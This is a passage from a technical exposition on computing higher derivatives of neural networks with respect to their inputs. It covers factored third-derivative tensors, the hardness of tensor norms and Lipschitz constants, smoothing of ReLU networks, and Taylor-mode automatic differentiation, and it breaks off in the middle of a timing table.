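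H = Σ_i F_i σ''(z_i) b_i b_iᵀ

When the input moves along r, three factors in each term change:

- σ''(z_i) changes at the rate σ'''(z_i) (b_i·r), which contributes F_i σ'''(z_i) b_i ⊗ b_i ⊗ b_i.
- F_i changes at the rate φ_i·r, where φ_i is the gradient of F_i. This contributes σ''(z_i) b_i ⊗ b_i ⊗ φ_i.
- b_i changes at the rate H_i r, where H_i is the Hessian of the unit's own pre-activation.

The changes in F and in b come from the same pairs of units. Take a unit i and a unit n in a later layer, and let G_ni be the derivative of z_n with respect to a_i. Moving the input changes the gain of n, and so changes F_i. Adding up these effects gives

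φ_i = Σ_n F_n σ''(z_n) G_ni b_n

The bend of i also makes b_n vary, because H_n contains the term G_ni σ''(z_i) b_i b_iᵀ. Substituting both expressions shows that the change in F_i produces b_i ⊗ b_i ⊗ b_n, and the change in b_n produces b_n ⊗ b_i ⊗ b_i and b_i ⊗ b_n ⊗ b_i. All three products have the coefficient F_n σ''(z_n) G_ni σ''(z_i), so their sum is symmetric, as required.

Define the symmetrised product S(b, b, v) = b ⊗ b ⊗ v + b ⊗ v ⊗ b + v ⊗ b ⊗ b. The third derivative is

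T = Σ_i S(b_i, b_i, v_i), with v_i = ⅓ F_i σ'''(z_i) b_i + σ''(z_i) φ_i

The part of v_i with σ''' comes from the unit itself, and the part with φ_i comes from its interaction with later layers. The φ_i require one more backward pass. For the last hidden layer they are zero, because F there consists of constant output weights. For earlier layers,

φ_i = Σ_n W_ni (σ'(z_n) φ_n + F_n σ''(z_n) b_n)

where n now runs over the units of the next layer only and W_ni is the weight from i to n.

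To test the formula on a network with two hidden layers, feed the output of the running example into one more tanh unit: h(x) = tanh(f(x)). At (0.5, 0) the three hidden units have these vectors:

| Unit | b | v |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, unit 1 | (1, 1) | (−0.056, 0.191) |
| First layer, unit 2 | (1, −1) | (0.028, −0.274) |
| Second layer | (0.393, 1.180) | (−0.210, −0.631) |

Adding the three symmetrised products gives T_111 ≈ −0.181, T_112 ≈ −0.543, T_122 ≈ 0.024 and T_222 ≈ −2.883. The layer recursion, which works upward from the input and uses neither F nor φ, gives the same four numbers. For a step of 0.1 along x2, including the third-order term changes the prediction from 0.33420 to 0.33372, which is closer to the network's true output of 0.33378.

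The formula needs two vectors per hidden unit. For a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 200 units, that is 627,200 numbers, less than a hundredth of the third-derivative tensor's 80.6 million distinct entries. Bakker and colleagues left out third derivatives with respect to the weights because they expected unwieldy formulas and possibly much higher memory use than for gradients. Neither concern is serious for third derivatives with respect to the inputs of a network with one output. At order four, two vectors per unit no longer suffice, because a later unit's σ''' can multiply b_i ⊗ b_i by a whole matrix of directions.

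### CP decomposition and rank

Writing a tensor as a sum of rank-one terms is called a CP decomposition, and the smallest number of terms that suffices is the tensor's CP rank. The *Tensor Cookbook* (2026) distinguishes the CP rank from the number of terms in a particular decomposition, which is only an upper bound on the rank.

Each symmetrised product consists of three rank-one terms, so the third derivative has a CP rank of at most three times the number of hidden units. In the last hidden layer, v_i is parallel to b_i, so the three terms merge into one. The third derivative of the network with two layers of 200 units therefore has a CP rank of at most 3 × 200 + 200 = 800. For comparison, almost every complex 784 × 784 × 784 tensor has rank 205,060, according to a formula that Borsoi and colleagues quote.

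The bound can still be loose. For the test network, which has three hidden units, the bound is 7, although no real 2 × 2 × 2 tensor has a rank above 3. Finding the exact rank is usually impractical. *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard* (Hillar and Lim, 2009) extends an earlier proof by Håstad to show that computing tensor rank over the real numbers is NP-hard.

If the first hidden layer is narrow, a Tucker decomposition is a smaller format. Every b_i and v_i is a linear combination of the rows of W_1, so the tensor equals a core tensor multiplied by W_1 along each of its three indices. Each index of the core ranges over the first-layer units, so with 20 units the core has only 1,540 distinct entries, however many layers follow.

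Unlike low-rank matrix decompositions, CP decompositions of third-order tensors are often unique, apart from the order of the terms and the scaling of the vectors within each term. The Hessian of the running example is a combination of (1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ and (1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ, but it also equals −0.363 (1, 3)(1, 3)ᵀ + 2.907 (0, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ, so the matrix alone does not determine which pair of directions belongs to the hidden units. The third derivative does determine the pair, because its two-term decomposition is unique when the two weight vectors are linearly independent, as they are here.

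Researchers have used this property to learn networks. *Score Function Features for Discriminative Learning* (Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar, 2014) proposed decomposing derivative tensors averaged over the inputs, and noted that the number of terms can exceed the input dimension, whereas the rank of a matrix cannot. Later work recovered the first-layer weights of networks with one hidden layer in this way, as Borsoi and colleagues describe. They explain that the approach is hard to extend to deeper networks because the directions belonging to later layers change with the input, so tensors from different inputs no longer share a fixed set of vectors.

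The symmetrised products in the deep formula cause a further difficulty, even at a single input. For any nonzero number t,

S(b, b, v) = [(v + tb)^⊗3 + (v − tb)^⊗3 − 2v^⊗3] / (2t²)

where ^⊗3 denotes the threefold outer product of a vector with itself. Every t gives a different decomposition into three rank-one terms. Hillar and Lim give an example showing that such a product has rank exactly 3 when b and v are linearly independent, and yet has no best approximation of rank 2. The two-term tensor n (b + v/n)^⊗3 − n b^⊗3 approaches S(b, b, v) as n grows, but its terms grow without limit and cancel each other. A program that fits rank-one terms numerically can drift off in this direction, which is a good reason to store b_i and v_i instead.

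### Cheap contractions and hard norms

In factored form, a contraction needs only dot products. Along a single direction δ,

T[δ, δ, δ] = 3 Σ_i (b_i·δ)² (v_i·δ)

With 400 hidden units and 784 inputs, this takes 800 dot products, or about 627,000 multiplications, once the vectors are known. Contracting with p and q and leaving the third index free gives a vector:

T[p, q, ·] = Σ_i [(b_i·p)(b_i·q) v_i + ((b_i·p)(v_i·q) + (v_i·p)(b_i·q)) b_i]

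No step builds the full array.

Robustness arguments depend on the spectral norm of T, which is the maximum of |T[p, q, r]| over vectors p, q and r of length 1. This norm is also the fastest rate, per unit of distance, at which the Hessian can change in operator norm at that input. By a theorem of Banach that Hillar and Lim use, the maximum for a symmetric tensor is attained with p = q = r, so searching over one direction is enough.

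The spectral norm of a symmetric matrix is easy to compute. It is the largest absolute eigenvalue, and repeated multiplication by the matrix finds it from almost any starting vector. An ascent method cannot get stuck at a suboptimal local maximum, because every local maximum of a quadratic form on the unit sphere is also a global maximum.

A cubic form can have many such local maxima. In the running example, T[u, u, u] reaches 1.60, the spectral norm, at u = −(1, 1)/√2, but it has another local maximum of 0.80 at (1, −1)/√2. A search that starts near the second direction would return half the true value.

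Hillar and Lim prove that computing the spectral norm of a third-order tensor is NP-hard, even for symmetric tensors. Their proof for the symmetric case uses the size α of a graph's largest stable set, the largest group of vertices with no edges between them. They assign a variable x_i to each vertex and y_ij to each unconnected pair, then build a cubic form by summing 6 x_i x_j y_ij over these pairs. By a theorem of Nesterov, the maximum of this form on the unit sphere is 2√(⅔(1 − 1/α)), which is 1.155 for α = 2 and 1.333 for α = 3. An efficient method for computing the norm would therefore also find α, which is NP-hard.

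The tensors in this proof can be third derivatives of small neural networks. Each product x_i x_j y_ij is a combination of four cubes, since

24xyz = (x + y + z)³ − (x + y − z)³ − (x − y + z)³ − (−x + y + z)³

and a tanh unit with zero bias supplies one cube at the input x = 0, where σ''' = −2. Four hidden units per unconnected pair therefore reproduce the whole cubic form. It follows that computing the spectral norm of a third derivative is NP-hard even for a network with one hidden layer, at a single known input, with the factored form in hand.

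This is a statement about the worst case and about high accuracy. Hillar and Lim's result on approximation rules out efficient methods with a relative error of about 1/(2N²) for tensors of input size N, which leaves room for coarser ones. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm and is easy to compute from the factors. Its square is

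Σ_(i,j) [3 (b_i·b_j)² (v_i·v_j) + 6 (b_i·b_j)(b_i·v_j)(v_i·b_j)]

In the running example, the Frobenius norm is 1.79 and the spectral norm is 1.60. The gap can be much larger with many inputs, because the Frobenius norm adds up contributions from all directions while the spectral norm depends only on the worst one.

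## ReLU networks, whose second derivative is zero almost everywhere

The Hessian and third derivative of a ReLU network are zero at almost every input, even if the gradient changes a lot nearby.

The masks, and therefore the gradient, change only when a pre-activation changes sign. Inputs that share the same combination of mask entries, called an activation pattern, form a linear region. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that each region is a convex polyhedron, with some unit's pre-activation equal to zero on each face.

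When the input crosses a face, a unit j switches on or off. The unit contributes F_j b_j to the gradient only when it is active, so the gradient jumps by F_j b_j. In a smooth network, the same unit would add F_j σ''(z_j) b_j b_jᵀ to the Hessian, and the gradient would change gradually over a range of inputs. Because of these jumps, a ReLU network generally has no finite curvature constant, even though its Hessian is zero almost everywhere.

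Take a margin with one input and one hidden unit:

f(x) = 1 − 5 ReLU(x − 0.1)

At x = 0 the margin is 1 and its derivatives of every order are zero, so its Taylor expansion around that point equals 1 everywhere. The true margin starts to fall at x = 0.1 and reaches zero at x = 0.3.

### How far the gradient stays fixed

Inside a region with a fixed activation pattern, every pre-activation z_j is linear in the input x, so the distance from x to the hyperplane where unit j would switch is |z_j| / ‖∇z_j‖. Lee and colleagues take the minimum over all hidden units, which is the exact radius of the largest ball around x with a fixed activation pattern. The gradient may stay constant over a larger ball, since neighbouring regions can have the same gradient. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the ℓ1 norm of ∇z_j replaces the Euclidean norm.

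In the one-unit example, the radius at x = 0 is 0.1. With ReLU in place of tanh, the two-unit example becomes ReLU(x1 + x2) − 0.5 ReLU(x1 − x2). At (0.5, 0), both pre-activations equal 0.5 and have gradients of length √2, so the radius is 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.354. Within this radius, the network's gradient is (0.5, 1.5) and the linear prediction is exact. If the second unit switches off, the gradient jumps to (1, 1).

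The method needs the gradient of every hidden unit. Lee and colleagues freeze the ReLU masks to make the network linear, then run it on a zero vector and on one unit vector per input coordinate. Subtracting the zero vector's result from each of the others gives all the gradients without backpropagation. In their training experiments, this was about twelve times faster than backpropagating from each unit.

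In a fully connected network tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each of the 10,000 test images lay in a different linear region, and the median radius was 0.0006. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by one grey level (1/255) moves the image by 0.0039, more than six times the median radius. A training penalty that enlarges the regions raised the median to 0.0092 with accuracy still at 98%, and to 0.0297 with accuracy at 97%.

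A constant gradient does not guarantee a robust prediction, because the gradient can still be large. A prediction can also stay the same while the gradient changes. On photographs with about 270,000 input values, where computing the radii required too much computation, Lee and colleagues searched near each of 1,024 images for the input whose gradient differed most from that of the original image. The ordinary network predicted a different class for only 42 of the inputs they found.

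### The Hessian of the loss

One can also differentiate the training loss instead of the scores. Singla and colleagues derived the loss Hessian of a ReLU classifier, Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, which is generally nonzero, and proved that it has no negative eigenvalues. Within a linear region, the loss therefore never falls below its linear approximation.

For a photograph, this Hessian is too large to store. Singla and colleagues instead factorise the small matrix in the middle, which has one row per class. Finding the eigenvalues and eigenvectors for ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 1,000 classes, took about 4.2 seconds on one graphics card.

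The formula uses only the class probabilities and the Jacobian at x, so it gives no information about nearby faces. In the one-unit example, the two-class loss is log(1 + e^(−f)). Its second derivative is p(1 − p) f'(x)², which is also zero at x = 0 because the slope there is zero. The Hessian of the loss measures the curvature that comes from the softmax, and it cannot replace the missing second derivative of the scores.

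### Smoothing the kinks

A third approach is to smooth the network first. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, in *SmoothHess*, average the output over Gaussian noise δ. If the noise has standard deviation s in each coordinate, the smoothed function is

f_s(x) = E[f(x + δ)]

where E is the expected value. This function has derivatives of every order. Averaging the Hessian of f over noisy inputs would not give its Hessian, because almost every sample would be zero. Torop and colleagues use a version of Stein's lemma, an identity for Gaussian variables, which needs only gradients:

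∇²f_s(x) = E[δ ∇f(x + δ)ᵀ] / s²

The right-hand side measures how the gradient varies with the displacement. In the one-unit example at x = 0, the slope is −5 when δ exceeds 0.1 and zero otherwise. The expectation is therefore −5 times the noise density at 0.1, so the kink's contribution is proportional to how likely the noise is to land near it.

The other common method replaces each ReLU with softplus, log(1 + e^(βz)) / β, whose sharpness β controls how closely it follows ReLU. One can then apply the formulas for smooth networks. The table gives both second derivatives for the example at x = 0:

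| Method | Weak smoothing | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | −0.0004 (s = 0.02) | −12.1 (s = 0.1) | −2.0 (s = 1) |
| Softplus | −0.02 (β = 100) | −9.8 (β = 10) | −1.2 (β = 1) |

The Gaussian-smoothed second derivative is largest in magnitude when s equals the distance to the kink. With a much smaller s the kink has almost no effect, and with a much larger s its effect is averaged over a wide region. No single scale is correct, so the choice should depend on the size of the perturbations of interest. With s = 0.1, the smoothed gradient and second derivative give a predicted margin of 0.22 at x = 0.3, compared with a true value of 0 and an unsmoothed prediction of 1.

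Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in each of d inputs has a typical length of s√d. Torop and colleagues therefore suggest s = r/√d for studying perturbations of length r. For 784-pixel images and r = 1, s is about 0.036.

The two methods behave alike in the example because softplus is also an average of ReLU over noise, though the noise is logistic rather than Gaussian. They differ in deeper networks, where each layer passes shifted values to the next because softplus exceeds ReLU by up to 0.69/β. The effect of these shifts on the output depends on the weights.

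Torop and colleagues demonstrated this with a two-input network trained to reproduce K·x1·x2, where K is 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the quadrant. At the origin, a method that weights all directions equally should give a mixed second derivative of 2.5, the average of K. SmoothHess gave about 2.5 at all but the smallest noise scales, where it picked up local irregularities in the trained network. The softplus value varied with β and was close to 2.5 only for a narrow range of β.

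They also measured how well each method predicts a class score at random points around an image. These are the mean squared errors for a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10:

| Prediction from | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsmoothed gradient | 0.30 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| Gaussian-smoothed gradient | 0.013 | 0.086 | 0.49 |
| Softplus gradient and Hessian | 0.0021 | 0.033 | 0.25 |
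| Gaussian-smoothed gradient and Hessian | 0.00098 | 0.022 | 0.12 |

Averaged over random directions, smoothing the gradient removes most of the error, and adding the Hessian reduces the rest by a factor of 4 to 13. For adversarial perturbations, adding the Gaussian-smoothed Hessian helped much less, lowering the classifiers' accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points more than the smoothed gradient alone. For the largest perturbations on CIFAR-10, it made the attack weaker. The full Hessian also takes a lot of compute and memory for large images, since it has around 10¹⁰ entries at the usual ImageNet size.

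*Second Glance* (Shahid, Rahulamathavan and Dogan) trains a second network to predict the first network's gradient, then differentiates the second network. The amount of smoothing depends on how the second network is built and trained, which makes it hard to control. On two tabular datasets, the signs of the resulting second derivatives matched those of interaction scores from a different type of model in 45.4% and 50.4% of cases. The paper treats this as validation, but random signs would agree about half the time.

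Some activation functions are smooth enough for a curvature constant but not for higher-order bounds. ELU, in its standard form, equals z for positive z and e^z − 1 for negative z. Its slope is continuous at zero and changes at a rate of at most 1, so the gradient of an ELU network is Lipschitz. But ELU's second derivative tends to 1 from the left of zero and 0 from the right, and does not exist at zero, so the network's Hessian can jump and in general has no Lipschitz constant.

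### Exact Lipschitz constants

For ReLU networks, one can avoid second derivatives by finding the local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest gradient norm in any region the perturbation can reach. In the one-unit example, this constant is 5 for any interval around 0 that extends past the kink. Dividing the margin of 1 by 5 gives a certified radius of 0.2, compared with a true distance of 0.3.

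The largest gradient norm is hard to find because there can be so many activation patterns. With one hidden layer and one output, the gradient is the sum of w_j b_j over the active units, where b_j is the input weight vector of unit j and w_j is its output weight. If the vectors b_j are linearly independent, every pattern occurs at some input, so n units give 2ⁿ candidates. The squared gradient norm is a quadratic function of the 0/1 mask that marks the active units, and maximising such functions is hard in general. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, use a problem of this kind to prove that computing the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

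Approximating the Lipschitz constant can also be hard. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, prove that for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation even within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network's description. The proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, that the logic problem 3-SAT has no subexponential algorithm.

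Jordan and Dimakis found that automatic differentiation can return a wrong slope at a kink. For example, the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But the PyTorch library sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, and therefore computes a slope of 2 at x = 0. Maximising over computed gradients could therefore overstate the Lipschitz constant. They prove that this does not happen for almost all choices of weights and biases.

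LipMIP finds the maximum gradient norm exactly by giving a standard solver a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables are the mask entries, each of which is 0 or 1. Linear constraints encode the forward pass, which ties the mask to the input, and the backward pass, which computes the gradient. For networks with three hidden layers of 20 units that distinguish the digits 1 and 7, this took 69 seconds on average for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.1.

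Methods that take less computation can be inaccurate compared with the exact values. On the digit networks, the largest gradient norm among random samples was 42% too low, and the product of layer norms, converted to ℓ∞, was 213% too high. CLEVER, which extrapolates from sampled gradients, was 37% too low on the digit networks but 28% too high on networks trained on synthetic data, so the direction of its error is unpredictable.

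*LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) extended exact computation to every p-norm by repeatedly splitting the input region. Units that may be on or off in a region get a mask entry anywhere between 0 and 1, which yields an upper bound on the gradient norm there. The algorithm takes the region with the highest bound, splits it where one of these units switches, and bounds both parts again. It ends when the region with the highest bound has a fixed activation pattern, because the bound is then exact. Stopping earlier still gives a valid upper bound. For a network with 10 inputs and three hidden layers of 30 units, the algorithm produced a first ℓ2 bound of 140 after 0.2 seconds and the exact value of 19.5 after 79 seconds.

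Later exact methods cover more kinds of networks but remain limited to small ones. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) handles any continuous piecewise linear activation function, including units that sort their inputs. Computing the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with 13 inputs and hidden layers of 20, 16 and 8 units took almost 11 hours, and the computation for the version with sorting units had not finished after 24 hours. Restricting the inputs makes the computation much faster. For a smaller network with sorting units, computing the global constant (4.23) took about six minutes, while computing the constant for inputs between −0.1 and 0.1 (3.32) took five seconds.

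A much faster general algorithm is unlikely. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers including the output, and n units per hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that enumerating them is essentially the best possible worst-case strategy under the exponential time hypothesis. Some special architectures are exceptions. For example, the ℓ1 constant can be computed in polynomial time if the architecture guarantees that the output is a convex function of the input.

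For deeper and wider networks, upper bounds such as Xu's remain the practical option. Xu's method works one layer at a time, using the range of inputs that can reach each layer to narrow the possible slopes of its units.

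## Computing exact higher derivatives at a point

At a single input, the chain rule gives every derivative of a smooth network exactly, apart from rounding. This avoids the search that makes it hard to find the largest gradient in a region. The amount of computation depends on the sequence in which a program applies the chain rule, and on whether it computes a whole derivative tensor or only a few contractions of it.

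### Forward and reverse mode

Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule to a program one operation at a time. Its two basic modes, applied to a network with one output, multiply out the same masked product, W_L D_(L−1) ⋯ D_1 W_1, from opposite ends.

Forward mode starts with a direction v at the input and multiplies it by W_1, then D_1, then W_2, and so on, alongside the ordinary forward pass. The result is the directional derivative ∇f·v, so the full gradient takes one pass for each of the d inputs. Forward mode can discard a layer's values once it has computed the next layer.

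Reverse mode starts at the output with the row W_L and multiplies toward the input. One sweep gives all d entries of the gradient, but it must keep every pre-activation from the forward pass because it uses the layers in reverse. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) recommends reverse mode for functions with more inputs than outputs, and forward mode in the opposite case. A margin has one output and often hundreds or thousands of inputs, so reverse mode suits its gradient.

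Let C be the number of multiplications in a forward pass of a fully connected network, one per weight. If we ignore the much smaller work per unit, computing the input gradient takes 2C multiplications, C for the forward pass and C for the reverse sweep. With 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 200 units, C is 197,000. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that gradients with respect to the weights also take only a small constant multiple of C, however many weights there are.

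### Hessian-vector products

The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes when the input moves along v. One can approximate it by subtracting the gradient at x from the gradient at x + rv and dividing by r. In the running example, f(x) = tanh(x1 + x2) − 0.5 tanh(x1 − x2) at (0.5, 0), a step of r = 0.1 along x2 gives −0.403 for the second derivative in x2, while the true value is −0.363. A smaller r reduces this error but makes the two gradients nearly equal, so subtracting them loses digits to rounding.

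*Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian* (Pearlmutter, 1993) avoids choosing a step size r by differentiating the gradient computation. Each equation in the forward and backward passes gets a companion equation for how fast the quantity it computes changes along the direction v. Pearlmutter wrote these equations for derivatives with respect to the weights. They are simpler for derivatives with respect to the inputs, because the weights stay fixed and the terms for changes in them disappear.

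With a dot for the rate of change along v, the forward companions start from ȧ_0 = v:

ż_l = W_l ȧ_(l−1), ȧ_l = σ'(z_l) ⊙ ż_l

The reverse sweep computes F_(l−1) = (F_l ⊙ σ'(z_l)) W_l, where F_l is the derivative of the output with respect to the activations of layer l. Its companion is

Ḟ_(l−1) = (Ḟ_l ⊙ σ'(z_l) + F_l ⊙ σ''(z_l) ⊙ ż_l) W_l

The sweep starts with Ḟ_(L−1) = 0, because the output weights are constant, and ends with Ḟ_0, which is Hv written as a row.

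In the running example with v = (0, 1), the pre-activations change at rates 1 and −1. Multiplying these rates by the units' coefficients in the Hessian, −0.727 and 0.363, gives the bracket in the companion equation, (−0.727, −0.363). Multiplying that vector by W_1 gives Hv = (−1.090, −0.363), the second column of the Hessian.

A single product takes 4C multiplications, as many as two gradients. For further directions at the same input, the program can reuse z and F, so each one adds only 2C. Using the d unit vectors as directions gives the full Hessian, one column at a time, in about 2dC multiplications, or about 310 million for the digit network.

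The input Hessian has the form W_1ᵀ M W_1, where M is the Hessian with respect to the first hidden layer's pre-activations, so it takes less computation when that layer is narrow. With 20 units in the layer, 20 Hessian-vector products give M, and two matrix multiplications then give the Hessian for all 784 inputs.

Many applications do not need the full matrix. Pearlmutter suggests using the products inside iterative algorithms, such as the power method, which finds the largest eigenvalues without storing H.

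### Why nesting becomes expensive

Machine-learning libraries let users compute higher derivatives by differentiating a gradient repeatedly. This is easy to program, but each round has to differentiate all the operations the earlier rounds added.

Nested forward mode does redundant work when every round differentiates in the same direction. The first round replaces every number in the program with a pair, its value and its derivative. The second round replaces both members with pairs, and after k rounds each number has become 2^k numbers, many of them duplicates. At order three, the eight numbers are the value, three copies of the first derivative, three copies of the second derivative, and the third derivative, so four numbers would suffice. At order ten, the program carries 1,024 numbers where 11 would suffice.

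Nesting reverse mode also makes the program grow exponentially, because each sweep at least doubles its length. Each sweep must also store the intermediate values of the longer program. *Computing Higher-Order Derivatives with AD* (Walther, 2025) quotes a textbook rule: "Never go back more than once!" Pearlmutter's method follows this rule by applying forward mode to a single reverse sweep.

Some published estimates overstate how fast the computation grows with the order. *A Quasilinear Algorithm for Computing Higher-Order Derivatives of Deep Feed-Forward Neural Networks* estimates the computation for nested differentiation to order n at roughly M^n for a network with M weights. This counts all n-th derivatives with respect to the weights, but a program that differentiates only with respect to the input doesn't compute these. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *HOPE*, timed nested differentiation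 on a network with one input and ten layers of width 1,024, which has more than eight million weights. Going from order nine to order ten increased the time from 1.9 to 5.4 seconds, a factor of 2.8, which is still exponential growth but with a small base.

### Taylor mode

Taylor mode propagates only the distinct values. *Efficient Explicit Taylor ODE Integrators with Symbolic-Numeric Computing* (2026) describes it as forward mode extended to higher-order directional derivatives. To differentiate along v, we move the input along the line x + tv. Every quantity in the network then becomes a function of t, and the program stores its jet, written here as its value and first k derivatives at t = 0. Dividing the j-th derivative by j! gives the j-th Taylor coefficient.

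The input's jet is x, v, 0, 0 and so on. An affine layer multiplies every entry by the weight matrix and adds the bias to the value only:

z = W a + b, z^(j) = W a^(j) for j ≥ 1

An activation function then combines the entries of each unit's jet. Through order three, the rules are Faà di Bruno's formula for a single direction:

- a^(1) = σ'(z) z^(1)
- a^(2) = σ''(z) (z^(1))² + σ'(z) z^(2)
- a^(3) = σ'''(z) (z^(1))³ + 3 σ''(z) z^(1) z^(2) + σ'(z) z^(3)

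The program repeats these two steps for each layer. The table follows a jet along x2 from (0.5, 0) through the running example and then through one more tanh unit, h(x) = tanh(f(x)):

| Quantity | Value | First derivative | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation, unit 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pre-activation, unit 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation, unit 1 | 0.462 | 0.786 | −0.727 | −0.565 |
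| Activation, unit 2 | 0.462 | −0.786 | −0.727 | 0.565 |
| f, weighted sum of the two | 0.231 | 1.180 | −0.363 | −0.848 |
| h = tanh(f) | 0.227 | 1.119 | −0.944 | −2.883 |

The last two steps show why a jet needs all its lower entries. The third derivative of h is the sum of a σ''' term (−2.633), a σ'' term (0.554) and a σ' term (−0.804), and together these terms use the first, second and third derivatives of f. The result matches the entry T_222 from the factored formula for this network's third derivative.

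A jet of order k costs (k + 1)C in the affine layers. The work in the activations grows with the number of integer partitions if the program uses Faà di Bruno's formula directly, but Walther notes that tailored rules reduce it to about k². For tanh, such a rule follows from the equation da/dt = (1 − a²) dz/dt. Let α_j, ζ_j and s_j be the Taylor coefficients of a, z and 1 − a². Comparing powers of t on both sides gives

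k α_k = Σ_(j=1)^k j ζ_j s_(k−j)

The right-hand side uses only coefficients of 1 − a² below order k, which the program has already computed. Each new coefficient takes a number of multiplications proportional to k, so computing all the coefficients up to order k takes about k² multiplications.

Taylor mode also works for layers that don't act unit by unit. Attention multiplies queries by keys, and the jet of a product follows from the product rule; for example, (uw)^(2) = u^(2) w + 2u^(1) w^(1) + u w^(2). Softmax needs similar rules for exponentials and division. In practice, coverage is a problem because every operation needs its own rule. The PyTorch implementation by Dangel and colleagues covers only a small number of operations, whereas TaylorDiff.jl, a Julia package, generates higher-order rules automatically from existing first-order ones.

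*A Quasilinear Algorithm* calls its version for fully connected networks n-TangentProp. It computes all derivatives up to order n along one input direction in O(n p(n) M) time and O(nM) memory, where p(n) is the number of integer partitions of n. The time bound overestimates the work for wide networks, because the partitions add work per unit, not per weight. The paper also simplifies n p(n) to e^√n, which is too small. At n = 10, n p(n) is 420 and e^√n is about 24. On a network with three hidden layers of 24 units, n-TangentProp's running time grew far more slowly with n than that of nested differentiation. Nested differentiation was faster at low orders, which the paper attributes to PyTorch's heavily optimised code.

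### Recovering the whole tensor

A single jet gives the contraction T[v, …, v] but not the individual mixed derivatives. *Evaluating higher derivative tensors by forward propagation of univariate Taylor series* (Griewank, Utke and Walther, 2000) shows how to recover all the mixed derivatives from jets along every vector whose entries are non-negative integers that sum to the order k. For d inputs there are (d + k − 1 choose k) such vectors, which equals the number of distinct entries in the tensor. The same jets also determine all the lower-order tensors.

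With two inputs and order three, there are four directions. In the running example they give these third derivatives:

| Direction | (3, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T[v, v, v] | −7.630 | −14.978 | −15.543 | −22.891 |

Each of these numbers is a known combination of the four distinct entries of T. For instance, the second one is 8T_111 + 12T_112 + 6T_122 + T_222. Solving the four equations gives

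T_112 = c(2,1)/9 − c(1,2)/18 − 5c(3,0)/162 + c(0,3)/81

where c(v) stands for T[v, v, v]. The result is −0.848, as before. The coefficients depend on the order and the entry but not on the network, so a program can compute them once and reuse them. Griewank and colleagues report that the approach has much simpler data access than propagating whole tensors, with a similar or lower operation count.

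The number of directions limits this approach to small inputs. The third-order tensor of a digit classifier would take 80.6 million jets. Its Hessian would take 307,720 jets but only 784 Hessian-vector products, because a jet returns one number per order, while the reverse sweep in a Hessian-vector product returns a whole row.

Combining the two modes is much cheaper for networks with one output. The second derivative along v is itself a function of the input. Its gradient is T[v, v, ·], so one reverse sweep over a second-order jet gives d entries of the contracted tensor. The identity

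T[p, q, ·] = ½ (T[p+q, p+q, ·] − T[p, p, ·] − T[q, q, ·])

then supplies the mixed directions. For the digit classifier, 307,720 sweeps replace 80.6 million jets. A narrow first layer helps again: if it has 20 units, 1,540 third-order jets with respect to its pre-activations determine the whole tensor, regardless of the number of inputs.

### Sums over many directions

The Laplacian is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the second derivatives along all input coordinates. In the running example it is −0.727, half the curvature along (1, 1). The Laplacian is a limited measure of sensitivity because positive and negative curvature cancel. But it appears in many physics equations, so researchers who train networks to solve them have worked on computing it efficiently.

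Plain Taylor mode computes a Laplacian with one second-order jet per coordinate. Dangel and colleagues tested this on a tanh network with 50 inputs and four hidden layers of 512 or 768 units. The Taylor mode in JAX, a library for numerical computing, was 50% slower than nested differentiation by Hessian-vector products. Taylor mode doesn't save operations here because each direction adds two vectors to either method: the first and second derivatives in Taylor mode, and the forward and reverse rates in a Hessian-vector product. Dangel and colleagues' own Taylor mode in PyTorch took almost the same time as nested differentiation, which suggests that much of the 50% came from the JAX implementation.

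The forward Laplacian, an earlier method by Li and colleagues, needs only one vector per direction. The second-order rule is linear in z^(2), so adding it up over all coordinates gives

Δa = σ''(z) ‖∇z‖² + σ'(z) Δz

where Δ is the Laplacian. The program therefore carries the value, the d first derivatives and a single running sum of second derivatives. For h = tanh(f) in the running example, ‖∇f‖² is 1.546 and Δf is −0.727. The formula gives −0.431 × 1.546 + 0.948 × (−0.727) ≈ −1.355, without computing the two second derivatives of h separately. In the JAX test, the forward Laplacian was about twice as fast as nested differentiation.

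Dangel and colleagues extend the idea to any order. In Faà di Bruno's formula for order K, the K-th derivative of z appears in only one term, and that term is linear. To compute a sum of K-th derivatives over R directions, a program can therefore add them up at every layer instead of at the end. This collapsed version of Taylor mode carries 2 + (K − 1)R vectors instead of 1 + KR, which is 52 instead of 101 for the Laplacian with 50 inputs.

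The PyTorch measurements follow this count closely. The table gives the time and memory that each additional input point adds when computing exact Laplacians on a graphics card. The memory figures include what is needed to train the weights afterwards:

| Method | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Nested differentiation | 0.61 ms | 4.4 MiB |
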